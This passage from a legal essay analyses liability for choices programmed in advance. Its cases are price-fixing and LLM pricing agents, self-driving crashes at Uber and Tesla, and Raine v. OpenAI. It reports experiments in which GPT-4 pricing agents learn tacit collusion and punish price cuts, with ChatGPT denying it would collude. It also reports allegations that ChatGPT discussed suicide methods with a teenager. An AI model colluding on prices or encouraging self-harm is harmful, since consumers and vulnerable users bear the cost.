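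David Topkins pleaded guilty to price fixing. The Justice Department's announcement of the charge, *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, called the case the antitrust division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce. The *Plea Agreement, United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015) put the affected sales at only $575,000 and calculated a guideline range of 6 to 12 months in prison. Prosecutors agreed to recommend the minimum fine of $20,000.

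The plea agreement lists three elements of the offense: a conspiracy existed, Topkins knowingly joined it, and it affected interstate commerce. None of these requires writing code, so the crime would have been the same if he had agreed on the prices and then typed them in by hand. If he had written identical code without speaking to anyone, because matching his rivals looked profitable, he would not have broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal statute against price fixing. Volkswagen's code was hard to explain innocently because it fitted the test schedule so closely. A rule that tells a program to match a competitor's price has an obvious innocent explanation, but in Topkins's case the conversations ruled it out.

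### High prices without an agreement

Economists have shown that pricing programs can reach high prices with no such conversations. Most of this work uses a simulated market from a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period both firms choose a price, and customers buy from one of them or from neither. In the version that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adapted from it, firm 1 sells

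q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A lower price wins customers from the rival and from people who would otherwise buy nothing. Solving for the price at which neither firm gains by moving alone gives about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

Calvano and his co-authors gave each firm a program that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q of the long-run profit from charging each price p in each situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the period before. After every period it updates one entry:

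new Q(s, p) = (1 − a) × old Q(s, p) + a × [profit just earned + d × best Q in the new situation]

Here, a sets how fast the program learns, and d sets how much weight later profit gets. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. The researchers gave the programs no information about demand, rivals or cooperation. After several hundred thousand periods, the programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit above the competitive level. They had also learned to punish price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then raised their prices back over several periods.

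Such long and costly trial and error would deter most real shops. Fish and colleagues removed it by replacing Q-learning with GPT-4, an already trained language model. They ran each version of the experiment 21 times, for 300 periods each time. Each agent saw its cost, its own sales and profits, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could communicate only through prices, and the researchers did not tell them that the rival was a computer.

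The researchers told every agent to maximize long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. Another added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of the product. In a later test of 12 runs, the researchers added to the second version an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which in theory should make a price cut more attractive. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. The two benchmark rows follow from the demand formula.

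| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Prompt mentioning lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| The same, preferring earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| Prompt stressing profitability | Higher still, sometimes above monopoly | Close to monopoly |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.7 |

Even with the prompt that pointed toward undercutting, the firms captured about 55 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

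To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The concerns about retaliation in the agents' notes therefore had some effect on their prices, though the researchers also erased the agents' other notes each time, which may account for part of the change. The runs used GPT-4, now an old model, but the main results held when the team repeated the work with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

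It is less certain how far this carries over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets. When Fish and colleagues mixed their two prompts, both firms still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the lower price earned more, which gives its rival a reason to switch prompts. The best field evidence concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German gasoline stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is what one would expect if the programs were responding to each other, but it does not show whether anyone intended the result.

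### What counts as an agreement

American courts have long allowed firms to watch and match one another's prices, provided they do so independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy suit alleging little more than parallel conduct cannot survive a motion to dismiss. Two shops that separately let language models set their prices have engaged in parallel conduct at most.

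Knowing more does not bring a shop owner closer to liability, as it does the chatbot company in the fasting example. A shop owner can read the experiments, expect the two models to keep prices high and hope that they do, without agreeing with anyone. Foreseeability doesn't help the prosecutor either, because Section 1 does not punish carelessness about high prices. The owner can even test both prompts and keep the one that earns more without making an agreement. But if the owner then phones the rival and they promise each other to keep using it, they have made an agreement, as Topkins did.

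Regulators could not solve the problem by reading the prompts, since both versions look harmless. Asking the model would not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

Shared software falls between these two situations. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 it accepted a civil settlement with the Justice Department, which had objected to the program's use of confidential data from competing landlords. *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, describes the terms. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Because the settlement restricts the program's inputs and outputs, nobody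 has to prove what a landlord knew or intended each time the program recommends a rent.

Without a settlement, plaintiffs have to connect the software's users to one another. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let a suit over another rent program, Yardi's, go ahead as a claim of outright price fixing. Judges dismissed two suits over hotel pricing software, against Cendyn and Caesars, mainly because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an agreement among the customers. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of what remained of the Cendyn case, holding that hotels do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same software.

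Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it, and does not depend on who typed the code. He was describing a prosecutor's position, and no court has yet ruled on it. The Singapore judges looked to the programmer's knowledge, but that programmer was also a director of the company that used the program. RealPage wrote its software for landlords to use in setting rents, so it matters more whether each landlord knew that rivals were also supplying confidential data and took part on that basis. The law firm A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rent-setting software but chose a civil suit instead.

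California and New York have statutes specifically about pricing algorithms. California's, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, which might include two shops using the same language model. A violation still requires a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. The statute mainly helps plaintiffs by letting them start a suit with less evidence that the firms didn't act independently. New York's, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that gathers and processes several landlords' data. Neither statute would cover two poster sellers whose separately chosen models had learned not to undercut each other, if the sellers had made no agreement and coerced nobody.

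## Self-driving cars: driving choices made in advance

Unlike a pricing program, which costs people money, the software in a car can kill them. An engineer may have decided how the car would behave months before a crash, but the law of road accidents developed around drivers who have about a second to react.

American courts make allowances for drivers who have only a second to react. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, jurors compare a driver who swerves the wrong way with a reasonable person in the same emergency, not with someone who had time to think. An engineer can't use this excuse, because they have time to run simulations, read crash reports, ask a colleague or postpone the release. One correction also reaches every car in the fleet, so taking a precaution is little burden, as it was for the fasting chatbot.

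Many states treat premeditated killing as the worst kind of murder, but only if the killer intended a death. An engineer who spends six months on a braking rule has planned how the car will brake, which does not by itself show that the engineer intended anyone to die.

### The rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that drives on ordinary streets under the driver's supervision. The update let cars roll at up to 5.6 mph through some intersections with stop signs on every road. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching the intersection at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have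 a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Drivers got the feature by choosing a mode named "Assertive". Claims Journal (2022) noted that the feature appeared to violate state laws requiring a full stop. After two meetings with the federal road safety regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with another update. Tesla knew of no related crashes. The recall report listed 100 percent of the cars as defective because they were all working as designed.

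If one of these cars had hit a cyclist, the list of conditions would have proved that Tesla meant the car to break a traffic rule. In many states, breaking a safety law is negligence in itself if the law exists to prevent that kind of accident. Tesla could have replied that the law binds the driver, who had switched the feature on. The list would not have proved intent to hit anyone, since the car was supposed to roll only when it detected no cyclist. But Tesla could hardly have called the collision unforeseeable, because it had written a condition about cyclists, and the car could still have rolled if its cameras missed one.

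### Uber's test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, was looking down. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

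| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "other" and vehicle |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It placed a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognized an emergency and began a one-second pause |
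| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Several earlier decisions produced this sequence. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past locations whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object.

Uber also built in the pause deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software delayed its response for a second without alerting the driver. If the danger remained after the pause and the permitted braking could still prevent the crash, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake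 hard merely to soften an impact.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg crossing the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its own system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

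The one-second pause sounds like the worst of these choices, but it may not have caused the death. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 meters away, traveling at 19.3 meters per second, when it recognized the emergency. Braking at a constant 7 meters per second squared from that instant would have given an impact speed of

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 meters per second,

or about 18 mph instead of the actual 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 meters per second squared for each second. Within that limit, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. A lawyer trying to prove that Uber's choices killed Herzberg would do better with the disabled Volvo brakes.

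The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. It showed that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. There was little doubt that the crash was foreseeable, since Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

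Mukherjee and Chang propose treating a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its developers took, and its predictive processing as evidence of their foresight. Uber does poorly on both measures because it accounted for jaywalkers in its employee training but not in its software, and relied only on a tired human's attention to make up for the gap.

No jury considered any of this. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages anyway. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the question of charges to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. One possible reason is that Uber had put a person in the car to take over in this situation, which makes it harder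 to prove that the company consciously disregarded the risk. However, decades of research had already shown that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails.

Local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The defense lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had removed the second employee. Even if that was true, Uber had only statistical knowledge that a crash would happen.

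### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed. McGee dropped a phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at 62 mph. The Tesla hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

Much of what happened was undisputed before trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not brake for them or warn McGee about them. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers engage it on county roads like this one. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts"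 for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

The judge dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim, as the defense law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains, which left the plaintiffs to attack the design and the warnings. They pointed to three missing features, listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026):

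- geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check whether the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

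Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her view that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

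The Chamber of Commerce argues that the missing features were not customary in 2019, that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that no car of the time would have saved a driver this reckless. The braking argument is serious, and Uber had the same worry. The argument that geofencing was not customary is weaker. General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system restricted to mapped highways, with a camera monitoring the driver, since 2017. Tesla's software limited Autopilot to 45 mph off the highway, so the car could already identify the type of road, and Tesla could have used that information to switch Autosteer off.

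Causation is a better ground for the appeal. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed limit, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from pressing it. The plaintiffs had to persuade jurors that Autopilot had made McGee complacent enough to look for the phone.

The manual helped both sides. It warned McGee, but it also showed that Tesla had considered where Autosteer was unsafe and then left the decision to the driver. The strikeout records brought Tesla closer to individualized knowledge, at least of which driver was dangerous, but Tesla still did not know who might be beside the road.

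### Choosing whom to hit

Uber's rule against hard braking in an unavoidable crash was a real instance of a problem that scholars usually discuss through a more dramatic hypothetical. An engineer writes a rule telling a car to swerve whenever it would hit fewer people by doing so. Years later, a car following that rule swerves to avoid three people it would otherwise have hit and kills a woman on the sidewalk. The question is whether the engineer committed battery or murder.

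Battery requires an intentional harmful contact. The engineer did not want the car to hit the victim, and the rule's purpose did not depend on hitting her, so intent would have to rest on the engineer's knowledge that the contact was substantially certain to occur. Jeffrey Gurney's *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), an early legal study of such programming, takes the possibility of intentional liability seriously. In one of its examples, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. That rider's lawyer could argue that the program made the collision certain once the situation arose, and that somebody had chosen it in advance.

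The manufacturer would reply that there was no identified victim when the engineer wrote the rule. Suppose a million cars each drive 12,000 miles a year, and the swerving rule kills one person every billion miles. It will kill about 12 people a year, so the engineer is practically certain that someone will die. But the Restatement does not treat this statistical knowledge as intent, and a murder charge based on knowledge would face the same difficulty.

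Someone who sets out to cause harm can't use not knowing the victim as a defense. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa farmer rigged a shotgun in an empty house to shoot whoever opened the bedroom door. He could not have known who that would be, but the state's highest court upheld damages, including punitive damages, for the trespasser whose leg it shattered. A car programmed to steer into a pedestrian because the impact would help it stop would resemble the shotgun, but the swerving rule is not meant to hit anyone.

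A prosecutor could still allege recklessness, but would have to show that the risk was unjustifiable. If each swerve spares three people, the rule kills 12 people a year and saves 36. The Model Penal Code's necessity defense covers conduct that avoids a greater harm than it causes, and its official commentary applies this even to killing, with the example of someone who floods a farm to save a town. Some states limit the defense to emergencies, which is a problem for an engineer who writes the rule before any emergency exists and is absent when one occurs. The law on spring guns suggests a way around this, because it judges the owner by whether they could lawfully have used the same force if present. By that test, the engineer's defense is as good as that of a driver who makes the same swerve.

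German law is much less willing to decide by the number of lives saved. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. Ivó Coca-Vila, a criminal law scholar, takes a similar approach in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (2018). He rejects both a rule that always protects the car's occupants and a rule that minimizes total harm, and looks instead to each person's legal position before the car acts. In his view, the car may not shift danger from the people already facing it to an uninvolved bystander, even to save more people, so the woman on the sidewalk has a right that the car stay out of her way.

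In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving reported that nobody could settle true dilemmas between one life and another in advance in a way that was ethically beyond question. It said that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. German criminal law can excuse people who act to save themselves or someone close to them. That excuse does not cover an engineer who plans the choice in advance, because the engineer is in no danger and does not know the people in the road.

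The commission banned any choice based on age, sex or other personal features, and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. But it accepted that a general program to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, though its members did not fully agree on how far that justification extended. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life priority over property and forbids weighing lives by personal features.

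The best argument for the swerving rule is that it lowers everyone's risk, judged before anyone knows who will be in the road and who will be on the sidewalk. In the example, deaths in these situations fall from 36 a year to 12. The argument holds if each person is as likely as anyone else to be in the road or on the sidewalk. But someone who walks a lot and never steps into traffic gets only the added danger, and Coca-Vila's objection is strongest for that person. The rule also requires a car that can count people reliably, and Uber's car kept switching between classifying one woman as a vehicle and as a bicycle.

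### Blame for planned choices

Jurors decide many of these questions, so it matters whether people blame a planned choice more than a reflex. Experiments offer only indirect evidence. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021) that people were angrier when a car chose to kill one kind of person over another than when it killed indiscriminately. They were angrier about a car that deliberately killed an old person instead of a child than about one that killed a child without choosing. This suggests that jurors would react badly to a written preference between victims, even if many of them share it.

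Other results suggest the opposite. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Bertram Malle and colleagues, 2015) asked people about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it toward one. Participants tended to blame a human more for diverting the train than for not diverting it, and the reverse for a robot. If jurors think this way about cars, a manufacturer could face more blame for leaving out the swerving rule than for including it.

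Neither experiment isolates the effect of planning, because a machine differs from a person in many ways besides when the choice was made. A direct test would keep the driver, maneuver and victim the same, and tell only some participants that the driver had chosen the maneuver months earlier.

People may also overlook the planner when there is a careless human to blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), described crashes in which a person and a car shared control. Participants mostly blamed whichever one made a mistake if only one did, but when both did, they put less of the blame on the car. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, and the jury in *Benavides* assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee.

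## Raine v. OpenAI: the Model Spec as evidence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Unlike Uber and Tesla, which had put their driving rules into code, OpenAI wrote many of its rules in English, published them and trained its models to follow them, with mixed success. The Raines are using those published rules as evidence.

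The Raines' allegations appear in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. No court has tested these allegations. According to the Raines, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began confiding in it. They allege that the model, GPT-4o, discussed suicide methods with him, treated his wish to die as reasonable, and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans. They also blame the model's memory, humanlike manner and flattery of users. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

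### What OpenAI wrote

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The first version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), came out on May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o. That version separates rules that users cannot override from defaults that they can. The next version at issue, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came out on February 12, 2025, and has four levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "platform" rule, but a user can change a "user" default just by asking.

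The lawsuit is mostly about two provisions of the Model Spec. One bans the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the other requires it not to "change or quit" a conversation about mental health. The Raines allege that OpenAI dropped an older policy of refusing to discuss suicide, then weakened its safeguards again two months before Adam died.

| Document | What the Raines allege | What OpenAI wrote |
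|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 Spec | Staying in the conversation became the primary directive | The ban on encouraging self-harm is a rule, and staying is only a default |
| February 2025 Spec | Self-harm came off the list of disallowed content, leaving only a call for extra care | The ban has its own heading at platform level, with a sample refusal |

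The 2022 wording is narrower than the Raines' description of it. A teenager who writes that he feels suicidal isn't asking for content that promotes suicide, so the guidelines did not clearly require a refusal. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post from the day the Raines sued, that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If that is right, OpenAI had used the supportive approach for more than a year before publishing it in the May 2024 Spec, and the Spec did not remove a working policy of refusal.

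When the Raines quote the 2024 default, they stop just before a sentence that refers back to the ban. They mention the ban elsewhere, but write that OpenAI imposed it "only after" telling the model to stay in the conversation no matter what. In the Model Spec, the ban comes first and outranks the default.

The family's lawyers have a better point about February 2025. In the 2024 version, the self-harm ban appeared under the heading for information hazards, next to the rule on chemical and biological weapons. In the 2025 version, information hazards were on the list of disallowed content, but self-harm had moved to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations". That section also contains the rule against helping someone build a bomb, so its mild heading doesn't mean the model may help with self-harm. The lawyers wrote in a press summary, *News Alert* (2025), that OpenAI had downgraded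 the ban to taking care, but they acknowledge in their complaint that the words "must not encourage or enable self-harm" were still there.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI made the ban impossible to follow by requiring the model to assume good intentions and forbidding it to ask users what they intended. The instruction not to ask comes from the 2025 rule on illicit behavior and applies to questions asked only to decide whether to refuse. The 2024 version encouraged clarifying questions.

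One change in the Model Spec's wording does favor the family. The instruction that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation, in the 2024 version, became "should never" in 2025.

### From the rules to the replies

If the Raines prove that ChatGPT sent every message they quote, then it followed the Spec when it acknowledged Adam's feelings and kept talking, but violated the Spec's ban when it discussed methods. OpenAI had already illustrated that ban with an example of a forbidden reply that starts to list methods.

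The Raines argue that the instructions produced the harmful messages anyway. They quote the 2025 passage on mental health in full but reduce it to a formula: acknowledge the emotion, provide reassurance, and continue the conversation. The formula leaves out the passage's warnings against "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior". It's hard to see how following the passage would produce a reply that treats suicide as reasonable.

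A more plausible argument is that the rule increased the risk without directing any harmful reply. The ban has to work every time, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. According to the family's lawyers, Adam was having about 300 chats a day by April, 17 percent of them with self-harm language, or about 50 a day. Over 30 days that would be about 1,500. If a model mishandled only one such message in 1,000, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in the month would be

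1 − 0.999^1500 ≈ 78 percent.

The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, and failures probably become more likely as a conversation goes on. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The Raines also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 that month, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in longer dialogues. Those figures are strong evidence that the model did not reliably follow the ban. But OpenAI published them after Adam's death, so they show what it knew beforehand only if it had run similar tests before he died.

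How much the Spec shaped GPT-4o is also uncertain. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts came from material it had used in training. GPT-4o came out five days later, so the published text could have had little effect on the model at launch. By February 2025 OpenAI was training its models on the Spec's principles, but it warned that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" them. The Raines point out that Adam's use rose steeply after the February version appeared. But the publication date doesn't show when the model changed, and his worsening condition could also explain the rise. To prove the connection, the Raines would need OpenAI's internal records, especially its instructions to the people who rated answers during training and the dates it updated GPT-4o.

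If OpenAI replies that the Spec prohibited the worst messages, a plaintiff could argue that the Spec is the design, that GPT-4o departed from it, and that the model therefore had a manufacturing defect. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. The Raines have not pleaded one, and the theory fits awkwardly because such defects usually affect a few units, while every copy of GPT-4o had the same training.

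### The case for staying in the conversation

Many clinicians would disagree with the Raines that refusal is the obvious safe design. In a 2005 experiment with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested the old fear that asking about suicide might plant the idea. They asked only some of the students about suicidal thoughts in a first survey, and those students were no more distressed or suicidal afterward than the others. A 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about them.

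Crisis lines train their counselors to ask directly, listen without judgment and keep the caller talking while they work out how to keep that person safe. If a chatbot answers a suicidal message with "I can't answer that", that reply may confirm the writer's belief that nobody wants to hear about it, and may lead them to a website that does discuss methods. OpenAI had these reasons for its rule whether or not it also wanted people to use ChatGPT more.

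However, the research concerns questions from people, not months of conversation with software, and it does not support discussing methods. A crisis counselor who stays on the line can also send emergency help, ask a relative to make the home safer, or call back the next day. The Spec instructed the model to offer hotline numbers and encourage people to seek help, but not to bring in another person itself. In a nearby example about a stranger outside a user's house, OpenAI marked contacting the police as overstepping by the model.

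Another of OpenAI's examples may help the Raines more than anything they quote. It concerns a user in the United States who admits to suicidal thoughts. OpenAI marked as a violation a reply in which the model says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line number. The approved reply also gives crisis numbers, but more warmly. According to the Raines, a group of clinicians urged OpenAI in September 2025 to have ChatGPT tell suicidal users that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support they need, and that they should call or text 988, the American crisis line. OpenAI had already considered an answer much like this and told its model not to give it.

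The realistic alternative was to keep responding, refuse every request about methods, and urge the user more strongly to seek human help as the danger grew. The Raines' comparison with copyright supports this. They note that ChatGPT refuses to print a whole book and ask why it could not do the same for suicide. But ChatGPT refuses only the request for the book and then continues the conversation, which is roughly what the Spec prescribed for requests about methods. Fortune (2025) reported that a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found inconsistent answers from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as well as ChatGPT when questions about suicide were less extreme but could still lead to harm.

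California law may require OpenAI to prove the benefits of its approach. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Evidence about crisis lines would help OpenAI only a little. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that suicidal users fared better with a chatbot that kept talking than with one that refused.

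### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own decision, so they did not consider the defendant's conduct a legal cause of the death. In California the result depends partly on the defendant's state of mind. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a person who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim was able to choose otherwise. A defendant who was only negligent is not liable for the suicide if the victim understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital has toward a suicidal patient.

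Intent can therefore decide whether a defendant is liable, as well as how much it pays. But *Tate* requires an intent to cause distress, and an instruction to help users feel heard doesn't show that intent, even if OpenAI wrote it to keep people on the site.

The Raines must also establish that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him. California's Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines have a good answer, which is that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging Adam as well as failing to refer him to someone else. Also in 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents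 of a listener who had killed himself, partly because the death was not a foreseeable result of the music. Unlike a song, however, ChatGPT was responding to Adam individually and could draw on what he had told it before.

The Spec helps the Raines most on foreseeability. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how the model could do harm by following a user's request. The Raines quote this but omit the next sentence, which requires refusal or extra caution for some categories of request. The omitted sentence helps OpenAI show that it took precautions, but not that the danger was unforeseeable.

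OpenAI nevertheless made that argument in its formal answer to the suit in November 2025. According to TechSpot, it attributed Adam's injuries to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI accuses him of breaking terms of use that required a parent's permission and prohibited both using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to show this, since it had written sample replies for suicidal users. Jurors could still assign Adam some of the fault and reduce the damages. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That fairly describes the length of the conversations, but not the replies that the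 Spec banned.

OpenAI has a stronger defense on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. An existing illness does not excuse a defendant who makes it worse, but it makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death. The referrals help OpenAI because they suggest that the model often followed the Spec, but they also help the family because they suggest that it detected danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has filed full transcripts with the court, but they are under seal, so nobody outside the case can compare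 the referrals with the harmful replies.

### "Intentional misconduct" and punitive damages

In the original complaint, the Raines mainly accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market without enough testing. In October 2025, they added the history of the Model Spec. Their lawyers wrote in the *News Alert* that the new evidence changed the theory of the case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

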